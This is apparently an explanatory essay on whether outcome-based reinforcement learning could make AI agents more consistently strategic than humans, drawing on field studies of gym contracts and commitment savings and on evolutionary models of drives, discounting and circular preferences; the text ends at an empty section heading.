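# Would Reinforcement Learning on Outcomes Produce More Consistently Strategic Agents than Evolution Produced in Humans?

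## What it means to act strategically, and how often people do

Acting strategically means choosing actions because they serve one's own long-term goals, checking whether they work, and changing course when they don't. People do this inconsistently. Someone may choose a career carefully and then spend ten years in it without asking whether it gives them what they wanted. One explanation is that humans evolved under conditions in which steadily pursuing a single distant goal seldom helped people survive and reproduce, so natural selection never gave them the disposition to do it. Companies train AI agents (language models that carry out a task by taking many actions in a row) partly by rewarding them when the task ends well. If this explanation is right, training that rewards completing long tasks might produce agents that pursue goals more consistently than people do.

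Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) is a well-known statement of the human half of this comparison. Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, posted the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong in response to another member's puzzle about a man who wants above all to become a great comedian and tries to do so by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. She adds more ordinary examples of her own. People go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type for hours every day still type with two fingers.

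She lists eight things that would help a person with a goal and that people do not do automatically:

- ask what they are trying to achieve;
- ask how they could tell that they had achieved it, and how to track progress;
- become curious about information that would help;
- gather that information, for instance by finding out how others reached the same goal;
- test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and keep track of which work;
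- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best;
- make sure that the goal is really theirs, and settle doubts in advance so that these do not keep draining their energy;
- use their surroundings and their company to keep themselves going through frustration and temptation.

She says people instead act from habit, or from impulse and convenience when something in front of them prompts it. Or they remember the goal and pick an action that feels associated with it, as when a would-be comedian watches a cartoon.

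To explain this, Salamon compares life to a calculus test. An eight-year-old fails the test because nearly all possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so the failure can be explained without supposing that the child fears success. Similarly, most courses of action do very little for any given goal, and she guesses that no evolutionary or cultural force has been strong enough to hold people to the few that would work. Her second reason is that humans are only just generally intelligent, and the verbal reasoning that leads a person to conclude that exercise is worthwhile has little influence on the motives that govern what the person does. Salamon supports her hypothesis with good examples but no measurements, and she ends the essay by asking readers whether the analysis seems right to them.

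### Four properties that can come apart

Salamon's list combines several abilities that a person can have separately, and four of them matter for a comparison with AI. The first is a long horizon, which means acting on consequences that lie far in the future. The second is consistency over time, so that Tuesday's choices serve the same goal as Monday's and do not undo them. The third, which takes up much of the list, is actively searching for effective means by finding things out, trying unfamiliar methods, and comparing results. The fourth is persistence that still responds to evidence, which means keeping at the goal through boredom and setbacks while dropping a method that has stopped working.

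Suppose a woman wants to speak Chinese with her husband's family. She has used a language app every evening for three years but has never tried to hold a conversation. Her horizon is long and her choices are very consistent, but she has not searched for a method that works or changed her approach in response to three years of evidence. Her brother-in-law spends two weeks comparing courses, finds an excellent tutor, and gives up after four lessons. He searches well but is not consistent. The woman fits the description of persistent goal pursuit fairly well, since she has continued to work towards the same goal across time, distractions and obstacles, but one would hesitate to call her strategic.

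In a short follow-up to Salamon's essay, the blogger chrislakin asks why a person who says they want to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo, and guesses that such people are pursuing something other than the stated result. If the woman wants to enjoy feeling like someone who studies, the app works very well for her. This makes it hard to show that people are unstrategic, because their conduct alone does not reveal which goal it was meant to serve. Good evidence needs some independent sign of what people wanted or expected, such as a forecast or a sum of money.

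Strategic behaviour also differs from consequentialist reasoning, which often produces it. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines this reasoning as doing X because one forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. (The ethical theory called consequentialism is a separate matter.) Searching for better ways to reach a goal usually requires some of this reasoning, but keeping to a good routine requires hardly any. A learner with a fixed lesson at seven each morning may make more progress than one who works out a new plan every day.

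In game theory, "strategic" has a narrower meaning. Morton (2000), in *The evolution of strategic thinking*, uses it for how agents choose when each takes account of the others' choices. A chess player or a price-setting firm is strategic in that sense. The language learner has no opponent, and most of what follows concerns goals like hers, where the planner is the only person likely to undermine the plan.

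### Two field studies

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. Billing records showed which contract each member chose, and card swipes at the front desk recorded every visit. At two of the clubs, newcomers could buy a monthly membership for $70 to $85, which renewed automatically until they cancelled. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired at the end of the year. A ten-visit pass cost $100. A newcomer should therefore choose a membership only if they will visit often enough to make it cheaper than buying passes.

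The study includes 866 people who began on a monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer. Over their first six months they came about 4.4 times a month and paid about $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 with the pass. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Those who joined before October 1997 lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 spent. Members were also slow to cancel, although they only had to send a letter or tell someone at the desk. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, which cost them $187. The economists calculate that someone who merely disliked the bother of cancelling would put it off for ten days at most.

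Overpaying can be sensible for a person who knows that a $10 charge at the door would keep them at home, because a membership makes each visit free. DellaVigna and Malmendier count this among the possible explanations, but it fits badly with the slow cancellations and with people's forecasts. In a separate survey of 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, health club users expected to go 9.5 times in the coming month, while the average in the three clubs was 4.2. Nobody recorded how often the people in the mall really went, so the gap is only suggestive. The survey also asked people whether they would take a $70 membership or the passes if they expected to go five times a month, and 30 of the 48 took the passes. Most people could therefore pick the cheaper option when given a realistic figure. They seem to have lacked that figure, which anyone could get by counting their visits.

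DellaVigna and Malmendier prefer to explain their results by overconfidence about future self-control or future efficiency, though they grant that pressure from sales staff could explain most of them. Either way, the members had paid for a means to a distant goal but didn't follow their plan, and they were slow to change their minds even after months of bills for a gym they weren't using.

The other study concerns people who saw such a failure coming. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to design a savings account that differed from an ordinary one only in restricting withdrawals. Clients chose a date or an amount and, except in an emergency, could not withdraw anything until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. The economists surveyed 1,777 current or former clients,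 whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. One group was offered the new account, another received a visit encouraging them to save in the usual way, and the third was a control group. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 accepted.

After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients who received the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. This difference was roughly 80% of what they had held before. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level, and the offer did not clearly raise average savings more than the encouraging visit did. There is stronger evidence that the offer increased the number of people who saved more. Clients who received it were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have raised their balance, and 6 points more likely than those who had the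 visit.

Such an account is a commitment device, which Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes as a restriction that people place on their own near-term choices to reach a more distant goal. Accepting one is strategic because it requires people to predict that they will be tempted later and to plan around that temptation. There is some evidence that the clients were doing this. Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked everyone to choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Women who were impatient when choosing between today and next month, but patient about the same choice six months away, were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. For men, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Some clients may also have been keeping the money from relatives as much as from themselves. *Commitment Savings Products in the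 Philippines*, later work by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin with the same bank's clients, found that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances after receiving the offer.

Even here, people followed through only partly. The account blocked withdrawals but did not require deposits, and about half of those who opened one never made another deposit. Only two of the 202 chose automatic transfers, which would have dealt with that problem, although many clients said they hardly used the accounts the transfers would have come from. But when date-based accounts reached their date within the year, all but one client left the money where it was. J-PAL (2021), a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve such trials of commitment savings and concluded that these products can help but that no single design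 suits everyone.

### What people manage over decades

People also finish medical degrees, pay off thirty-year mortgages and bring up children, so the evidence from gyms and savings accounts should not be generalised too far. Much of this consistency depends on arrangements that make it easier. Ashraf and colleagues mention mortgages and pension plans as commitment devices that people in rich countries use without thinking of them as such. They also report an American scheme, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months. The employees had chosen to join, so the figures do not show what the scheme would do for everybody. They could leave at any time but mostly did not bother, because the scheme was designed so that the sort of inertia that cost gym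 members $187 would keep them saving.

Organisations can act more strategically than individuals. In 1961 the American government set itself the goal of landing a man on the Moon, and in 1969 it did so, although many of the people who worked on it presumably neglected goals of their own. A large organisation can assign the items on Salamon's list to different offices, so that one defines success, another tracks progress and a third compares suppliers. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the argument to the whole species. With the same brain design that they had in Pleistocene Africa, humans invented language, science, industry and the rest of the modern economy without examples to copy. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, credits this to the human capacity for finding actions that lead to desired results. Rivalry between firms and the copying of whatever happened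 to succeed must account for some of it too, and neither requires any individual to be consistent for long. Still, people can pursue distant goals with effort and outside support, though they do so much less reliably when left alone.

### From people to trained agents

The argument moves from people to AI by comparing three processes. One is natural selection, in which inherited traits become more common when those who carry them leave more surviving offspring. This happens without foresight. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* contrasts selection, which depends on a trait's actual consequences, with a human theorist, who has to imagine the link between the trait and reproduction. The ancestral environment is the range of conditions under which natural selection shaped human decision-making.

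Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people. Byrnes calls this imitative learning, since a system that can predict what a skilled person would do next can also do it.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the final result but not the individual steps, and an update to the weights makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. An episode is one attempt, from the start of the task to the scoring. The training changes the model's policy, which is the rule, held in its weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

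Salamon's essay concerns people only. Extended to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. People are often unstrategic. They fail to pursue their own long-range goals consistently, even when they have the means to do so.
2. Selection in the ancestral environment explains this. It fitted human choice to conditions in which steady pursuit of one distant goal did not reliably lead to more offspring.
3. Outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks selects for goal pursuit more directly, because the model earns its reward by reaching the goal.
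4. So agents trained in this way will be more consistently strategic than people.

The gym and savings studies support a modest version of the first premise. They show that people fall short of their own plans in ways that cost them money, and that some of them know it, but they don't show why people fall short.

The second premise has to explain why selection made people tenacious in pursuing intermediate drives (desires for things that usually led to reproduction, such as meals and mates) but much less so in pursuing plans that take twenty years. According to *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prehistoric humans did better if they actively pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or an attractive mate. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, argues that animals in general could get past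 a wider range of obstacles if they had flexible ways of pursuing an outcome. Salamon's remark about intelligence also suggests a rival explanation. If people are unstrategic mainly because their reasoning is weak and poorly connected to their motives, then a more capable machine might be more strategic whatever its training rewarded, and the history of selection would add little support to the argument.

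*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* offers a rough argument for the third premise. To reach a distant goal, a system has to keep pursuing it as obstacles arise, and a system that does this will look from the outside as though it wants something. That is plausible for the length of a task. But strategic behaviour means serving one's own longer-range goals, and a model that works persistently on a piece of software until the episode ends may have no goal that lasts beyond the episode.

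The calculus test applies to machines as well as children. An agent will fail to be strategic by default unless something keeps it to the few courses of action that work. The argument therefore depends on whether rewarding outcomes does this, and how strongly it affects a model that has already learned from human writing. The answer could differ from one property to another. Training might make an agent far more persistent than a person within a task without making it plan beyond that task at all.

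## Why natural selection gave people many drives instead of one long-range goal

Natural selection has a single criterion, the number of surviving offspring, whether an individual's own or those of relatives who share its traits. Yet people do not want descendants above everything else or plan their lives accordingly. The reason bears on the argument's second premise, that the ancestral environment is responsible for people's lack of steady pursuit of long-range goals.

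*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that it is a mistake to expect organisms to pursue reproductive success as a goal. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem for the organism's ancestors. Organisms receive their genes at conception, so their adaptations can reflect only conditions that earlier generations met. If those mechanisms still help an organism reproduce, it is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter. The usual summary is that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness, which is roughly the expected number of surviving offspring. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Thou Art Godshatter*, popularised the idea among people who think about AI. For example, a taste for sugar led hungry ancestors to ripe fruit, and today it leads people to eat ice cream without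 calculating the effect on their descendants.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that organisms do not literally follow a single rule such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. They disagree with biologists such as Robin Dunbar, who suggested that one such rule may underlie the varied behaviour within a species. They accept that this idea can be useful for building models, but say that taking it literally confuses the process that made the organism with the mechanisms inside it. Organisms do have goals, such as being warm enough, in the sense that some of their mechanisms adjust behaviour until the body or the world matches an internally represented state.

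Modern birth rates seem to support Tooby and Cosmides. As countries grew richer, people had fewer children and consumed more. Falling birth rates alone do not settle the matter, because a defender of the single rule could argue that parents were investing more in each child. But that argument does not explain why some people who can afford children decide to have none.

### What ancestors learned and what individuals can see

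It is puzzling that natural selection never made people want descendants above all else. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why a rational creature should care about food for its own sake, since one that wanted only offspring could work out that it had to eat. Economists represent wants by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and assume that the agent takes the action with the highest expected number. In these terms, the puzzle is why human utility functions include food, sex, warmth and prestige when offspring alone would seem to be enough.

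The economist Arthur Robson has worked on this question for more than two decades. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), he borrows a comparison from Ken Binmore, likening nature to an employer and the individual to an employee who has to act on the employer's behalf. This is shorthand for an undirected process in which utility functions that lead to more offspring become more common. The comparison is useful because employers and employees usually know different things, a difference Robson illustrates with food. Over thousands of generations, individuals who liked nourishing food left more offspring, whatever they believed about nutrition. A taste for such food can therefore be inherited, but individuals have to find out for themselves where this week's game is.

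Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, turn this into a small model. An individual divides its time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each one. Each place yields the food with some probability, and the individual's rate of producing offspring depends on how much of each food it gets. If these probabilities stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix both the diet and the foraging places, leaving the individual nothing to decide. But if they change too fast for genes to follow, and the individual can observe them, it does best when its utility function is the same function that links foods to offspring. It then chooses where to look based on what it observes, while its preference for a balanced diet comes from selection on its ancestors.

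The same reasoning explains why selection favoured wants over fixed routines. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, point out that seeking status may require a person to hide food in one setting and get an education in another. They add that the best investment can change from clearing fields to learning a programming language in too few generations for selection to respond. Selection had time to produce a taste for status but not one for programming. Wants also take less storage. Robson notes that a creature with a separate instruction for every pair of options would need 4,950 instructions to choose among 100 foods, whereas a ranking needs only 100 values.

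Rayo and Robson consider a creature born with all the knowledge that its ancestors' history contains. It would need no drives, because it could aim directly at having offspring. But people aren't born knowing, for instance, that the match between their own immune system and a mate's affects their children's health. Some evidence suggests that mates with compatible immune systems smell good to each other. If so, the pleasure of the smell can guide people toward a compatible mate without that knowledge.

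They also calculate how strong a drive should be. In their simplest example the individual chooses an action *x*, and its fitness *y* falls with the square of the distance between *x* and the best action, which nobody knows exactly. Ancestral history points to an action *s*. The individual's own observations point to an action *t*. The best choice is an average of the two, *x* = *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*t*, where *λ* is the share of the total precision that belongs to the ancestral estimate. The individual doesn't know *s*, but it will make this choice anyway if its utility is

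*U* = *y* − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] (*x* − *s*)².

The second term is the drive, which makes the individual uncomfortable when it strays from what worked for its ancestors. If the individual's own observations are perfect, *λ* is zero, the drive disappears, and the individual cares only about offspring. If the ancestral estimate is three times as precise as the individual's, *λ* is 3/4 and the drive has a weight of 3. As the ancestral estimate approaches perfection, the drive outweighs everything else.

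Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the many river crossings are more dangerous in total. Hardly anything a hiker might observe would make it wise to walk up to a bear, so a strong fear of bears does little harm. Whether to cross a river depends much more on what the hiker sees there. This anecdote doesn't test the theory, but it illustrates the prediction that drives should be strongest where an individual's own judgement would have added least.

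### Why offspring are poor teachers

Robson argues that an individual will have too few offspring to learn what is good for it by counting them. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and to one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual with no inborn preference tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. It will commit to the worse option, B, one time in three.

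An individual born preferring A never makes this mistake and averages 5/3 offspring, while experimenters average 14/9 from the options they settle on. If the two types began in equal numbers and bred at those rates, the type with the inborn preference would outnumber the experimenters by about two to one after ten generations.

Real differences between foods are often much harder to detect. As an illustration, suppose someone wants to know which of two foods is better and compares the outcomes that follow each. A standard formula gives the number of observations needed for each food as

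*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²,

where *d* is the true difference between the foods, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The two constants allow a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If *d* is 0.1, the comparison takes about 1,570 observations of each food. If *d* is 1, it takes about 16.

The number of surviving children is probably like the first case, because disease, accidents and luck affect it far more than any one food does. If each birth counts as one observation and each parent has eight children, the comparison would require the complete reproductive lives of nearly 400 parents. Whether a meal relieves hunger is more like the second case, because the effect is large and soon apparent. For that comparison, 32 meals would be enough.

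An animal can choose between foods without statistically significant evidence that one is better. But a parent who raised four children on each of two foods and then picked the one that seemed better would be right only about 56% of the time if the true difference were 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 92% if it were one standard deviation. Selection in effect pools the results of thousands of parents over many generations, so it can favour a taste whose benefit no single parent could have noticed.

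Once an animal has a taste for food, it can quickly learn about everything that leads to food. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food without knowing how often each would provide it. They gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), also by Robson, proves more generally that individuals whose utility reflects their expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to unknown odds, using a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities.

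Robson also compares drives to the scores in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The program could not follow every line of play to checkmate, so it searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the position by the remaining pieces and their placement. Such scores can come from statistics on many complete games. A queen is valuable only because having one makes winning more likely, but a program built to protect its queen will usually play better than one that ignores everything except checkmates its search can find.

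### When an agent misjudges its own information

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming a different weakness. Their agents have useful information about what will help them reproduce but misjudge how much each piece is worth.

In the model, an agent makes one decision, whether to accept or reject an option. Accepting leads to success with probability *p* and rejecting with probability *q*, and both vary from one occasion to the next. For example, the option could be a meal, and success could be surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent estimates each probability from a separate signal. The crucial assumption is that it must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is reliable and the other is mostly noise. It values success at 1, and it may also get a utility *y* from eating. It eats when the estimated chance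 of success from eating, plus *y*, exceeds the estimated chance from not eating. Mutations produce agents with different values of *y*, and the value that makes success most likely takes over the population.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best utility for eating, *y*, makes the agent indifferent exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for it. If the agent already judges those borderline cases correctly, the best *y* is zero, and it should care only about success. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better with the single aim of having as many descendants as possible than with any extra liking for food or sex. If the agent misjudges the borderline cases, a utility for eating can correct the error.

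One of their examples shows the size of the effect. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that the agent sees it perfectly. The chance of success without the meal is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the true chance. Since that impression averages 1/2, the agent is on average too optimistic about going without. The best correction is *y* = 1/3. An agent that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time. Adding the liking for food raises this to about 52.5%, and an agent that knew the truth would reach 55.6%. The drive therefore makes up for part of the harm from bad information, but it also leads the agent to eat some meals that it should have refused.

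Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust an agent's tastes more easily than it can improve the agent's beliefs. In the model, an agent with no liking for food eats whenever the signal in favour of eating is higher than the other signal. Changing the rule that converts signals into estimates doesn't affect this choice, so long as higher signals still give higher estimates. To choose differently, the agent would need a separate rule for each sort of signal. In the real world, they argue, small mutations can easily make someone like carrots a little more, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require a search through vastly more possibilities. They add that a summary of what science knows about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

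They admit that no real creature uses one rule for everything. Their result needs only the weaker and plausible assumption that people process information coarsely compared with the variety of situations they meet. The exact values of *y* depend on invented distributions, so the model can show that drives would help such agents, but not how strong any human drive should be.

The model also shows how useful drives can produce temptation. Suppose the agent either finds a steak in front of it or has to hunt for one. It judges the hunt fairly well, because it can see how dangerous the hunt would be. It is poor at judging whether it can safely skip a meal, because it can learn little about the next famine even from many good years. It would therefore do best with a strong push towards the steak at hand and a weak push towards the hunt, but a liking for steak applies equally to both. Selection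 can separate the two cases by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. In one numerical example, the best liking for steak is 1/8 and the best penalty for refusing a visible steak is 1/4, so the total push is 3/8 when the steak is there and 1/8 when it is not.

An agent built like this may stay out of the steakhouse even if it is sure it would order the salad, because sitting near the steak would be unpleasant. Its preferences change when the food arrives. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a bias towards immediate rewards could have evolved for similar reasons. On their account, such inner conflict would have arisen in the ancestral environment because it helped people to have children, not from a mismatch between old tastes and new surroundings, and better-designed surroundings might reduce it but not remove it.

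### Three conditions for drives to win

Together, these models imply that intermediate drives serve reproduction better than a single wish for descendants under certain conditions. One is that the individual has some useful information of its own, since otherwise fixed routines would work as well as drives.

- **Feedback about the final goal is sparse and late.** An individual that had thousands of offspring, and saw at once how each had fared, could learn for itself what led to more of them. Samuelson and Swinkels make a related point about danger. If a poisonous mushroom usually makes people sick before it kills anyone, those who eat it can learn to stop. A swamp with deadly snakes may give no warning until the fatal bite, so an inborn fear is more valuable there.
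- **The individual has poor causal knowledge.** It doesn't know how food, mates or allies affect its number of descendants, or it misjudges the evidence that it has. As this knowledge improves, the drives have less to correct, and with perfect knowledge they only get in the way.
- **The link between the drive and reproduction is stable.** Tastes can carry the experience of ancestors only if what helped them still helps their descendants. Where the link breaks, people go on pursuing the drive. Contraception allows them to have sex without having children, and Rayo and Robson accept that in such changed conditions the arrangement may no longer be the best one.

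All three conditions plausibly held for food, warmth and sex for most of human history. The conditions are not limited to living things, and a process that trains an AI agent could meet some of them and not others.

### If people can reason about distant ends

One objection is that humans, unlike great tits, can foresee the consequences of their actions decades ahead, and most adults know that sex can lead to children. Once humans could reason this way, the objection goes, a wish for descendants should have been enough on its own.

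The models explain part of why natural selection did not rely on reasoning alone. Rayo and Robson's agent reasons perfectly from everything it has observed, but it still does better with drives because it can't deduce facts it has never had a chance to learn. A brilliant hunter with no science, for example, would not have known which nutrients an unborn child needs. Extra brainpower also had drawbacks. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the energy that human brains use and the danger that babies' large heads pose to mothers in childbirth.

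Robson adds that wants probably evolved before reasoning. Brain structures involved in reward are very old, whereas the frontal lobes, which handle much of deliberate decision-making, expanded more recently in humans. Reasoning would then have developed in creatures that already had drives, and would have spread by helping to satisfy them. Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that even planning depends on inherited ways of classifying situations, so it is always shaped by the past. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios neglect several ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

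Some experimental evidence also suggests that reasoning needs help from feeling. Robson describes a study in which Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and moderate losses, for an overall profit. The other two gave larger gains but occasional enormous losses, for an overall loss. Healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could explain why, and their skin responses indicated unease about the bad ones. Players with damage to part of the frontal lobes showed no such response, and they kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood that those decks lost money. Results from people with brain damage may not tell us much about healthy people, but these fit Anna Salamon's remark that people's verbal reasoning has little influence on what they do.

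In these models, selection favoured drives because causal knowledge was poor. Her suggestion that people are unstrategic because they reason poorly is therefore part of the evolutionary explanation, though it had looked like an alternative. A species that had understood its world far better from the start might have evolved fewer drives.

But the objection is partly right, because in both Rayo and Robson's model and Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the agent still values offspring or reproductive success, and the drives are added to this. The models explain why people do not want *only* descendants, but they are compatible with a person who wants grandchildren very much and plans for them. Such a person is harder to reconcile with Tooby and Cosmides's view, because they deny that selection's criterion becomes the organism's own goal.

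The models also do not directly cover the goals that people most often neglect, such as becoming a comedian or learning Chinese, which are different from having descendants. A person could in principle pursue such goals with complete consistency for the sake of status or affection. An ambitious surgeon, for example, may be driven by status for thirty years. Having many drives makes people inconsistent only when the drives conflict, or when one grows stronger because its object is present. Samuelson and Swinkels show how selection could have favoured agents with such drives, but a model of what would have been advantageous cannot establish whether it did so in humans, which is a historical question.

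## How well the ancestral environment explains unstrategic behaviour

The models of drives explain why people might want many things at once, but that isn't enough to support the argument's second premise. One way to test the premise is to ask whether a rule that once served people well would produce particular failures today. Impatience is a good first case because it is similar to the failures Anna Salamon described, and several theorists have tried to explain it.

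### Impatience

In the early 1980s the psychologist George Ainslie found that many people would take $50 immediately over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. The extra wait is six months in both cases, so someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would make the same choice both times, because each month of delay would shrink a reward by the same fraction.

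*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) offered a reason why such answers might make sense. Something may destroy the reward during the wait. The person who owes the money may die, or a rival may eat the fruit. If this risk has a constant rate *λ* per month, the chance that the reward still exists after *t* months is *e*^(−*λt*). Someone who knows *λ* should multiply the reward by this chance, which amounts to discounting at a constant rate.

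But people rarely know the rate. Suppose that they consider low rates likelier than high ones, with the probability density (1/*k*)*e*^(−*λ*/*k*), whose mean is *k*. The chance that the reward survives is then the average of *e*^(−*λt*) over all the possible rates:

∫₀^∞ *e*^(−*λt*) (1/*k*) *e*^(−*λ*/*k*) d*λ* = (1/*k*) / (*t* + 1/*k*) = 1/(1 + *kt*).

In hyperbolic discounting, the discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post about Sozou's result, explains the intuition that a deal still available after 80 months probably faces a low risk, so it will probably still be available after 100.

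A *k* of 0.25 per month produces Ainslie's pattern. The $100 in six months is worth 100/(1 + 1.5) = $40 now, so the person takes the immediate $50. When both rewards are three months further away, the $50 is worth 50/1.75 = $28.57 and the $100 is worth 100/3.25 = $30.77, so the person prefers to wait.

The pattern appears only if *k* lies between 1/6 and 1/3, which means a 14% to 25% chance of losing the reward in the first month. It would be strange to expect that much risk from a psychologist's promise, but not from a bush full of ripe fruit. An evolutionary account would therefore treat the discount as an inherited expectation rather than a judgement about this promise.

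However, the model does not explain why people abandon their plans. Suppose the person chose the $100 in nine months, and after three months neither reward has disappeared. They have learned that the risk is probably lower than they feared, so their expected rate has fallen from 0.25 to 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. The $100, now six months away, is worth about $54 to them, so they still prefer it to an immediate $50.

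The economists Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* with an example about tax. In February most people would rather do seven hours of paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as April approaches they want to put it off. By Sozou's reasoning, they should instead become more determined to do it on the earlier date. His model covers people who give different answers to two new offers, whereas the gym members and savers described earlier had trouble keeping to a plan they had already made.

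Dasgupta and Maskin therefore propose a model in which the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip the bush at any time. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and should be ripe by day 5, and the blackberries are worth 125 and should be ripe by day 10. Each has an 8% chance of ripening on any day before then, and the crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 72 calories to the bird and the raspberries about 68, so it watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 5, the raspberries are about to be worth the full 100. The blackberries have half as many days left to ripen early and are worth only about 91, so the bird should switch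 to the raspberries.

In this setting, a bird that foresaw the switch would have no reason to prevent it. Switching becomes a mistake when rewards never arrive early, as in a laboratory. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the animal cannot tell the two settings apart and so feels the usual urge to switch.

They compare the model with experiments on pigeons by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and Ainslie. Each pigeon chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could switch afterwards. It could also peck a third key that removed the option to switch. Few pigeons used this key at first. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the small meal, and many of them then waited for the large one. They were using a commitment device, as the clients of the Philippine bank did.

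The theory predicts this pattern, but so does any other theory in which pigeons have an urge they can learn to block. The experiments do not show that uncertain ripening times produced the urge.

### A forager that chooses in circles

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A while getting food as fast as possible. Economists regard such circular choices as a basic failure of rationality, because no ranking of the three options could produce them.

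The result in the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* rests on two premises. The options available now indicate what will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. An example with invented numbers shows how these premises produce circular preferences. Suppose a bird gains an average of one unit of energy a minute when it is away from the foods on offer. It then gives up one unit for each minute it spends eating them.

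| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Gain after the cost of time | If the bird eats something else first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20 | 4 | 16 | It stays for 5 minutes, then leaves |
| Nut | 30 | 10 | 20 | A rival takes it half the time |
| Grub | 14 | 2 | 12 | A rival takes it half the time |

When the bird finds two foods together, it should start with whichever gives the larger total.

- **Lizard and nut:** starting with the lizard gives 16 plus half of 20, or 26. Starting with the nut gives only 20, because the lizard will have gone.
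- **Nut and grub:** starting with the nut gives 20 plus half of 12, or 26. Starting with the grub gives 12 plus half of 20, or 22.
- **Lizard and grub:** starting with the grub gives 12 plus 16, or 28, because the lizard will still be there. Starting with the lizard gives 16 plus half of 12, or 22.

The bird therefore takes the lizard over the nut, the nut over the grub, and the grub over the lizard. If an experimenter offered the same pairs but always removed the food the bird did not choose, the bird would do best to take the food with the larger gain. A bird that kept to its old rule would pick the grub over the lizard and lose four units.

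The economist Herbert Gintis was not surprised by the result. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), he argues that such choices only seem circular because there are really more than three options. In the example, the bird is comparing "grub, then lizard" with "lizard, then perhaps grub", and it ranks these sequences consistently.

The bird perfectly pursues one goal, energy per minute, even though its choices look chaotic when listed. Circular choices are therefore poor evidence that an animal, a person or a machine lacks a steady goal, unless we know what it expected to happen next.

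### Rules for a changing world

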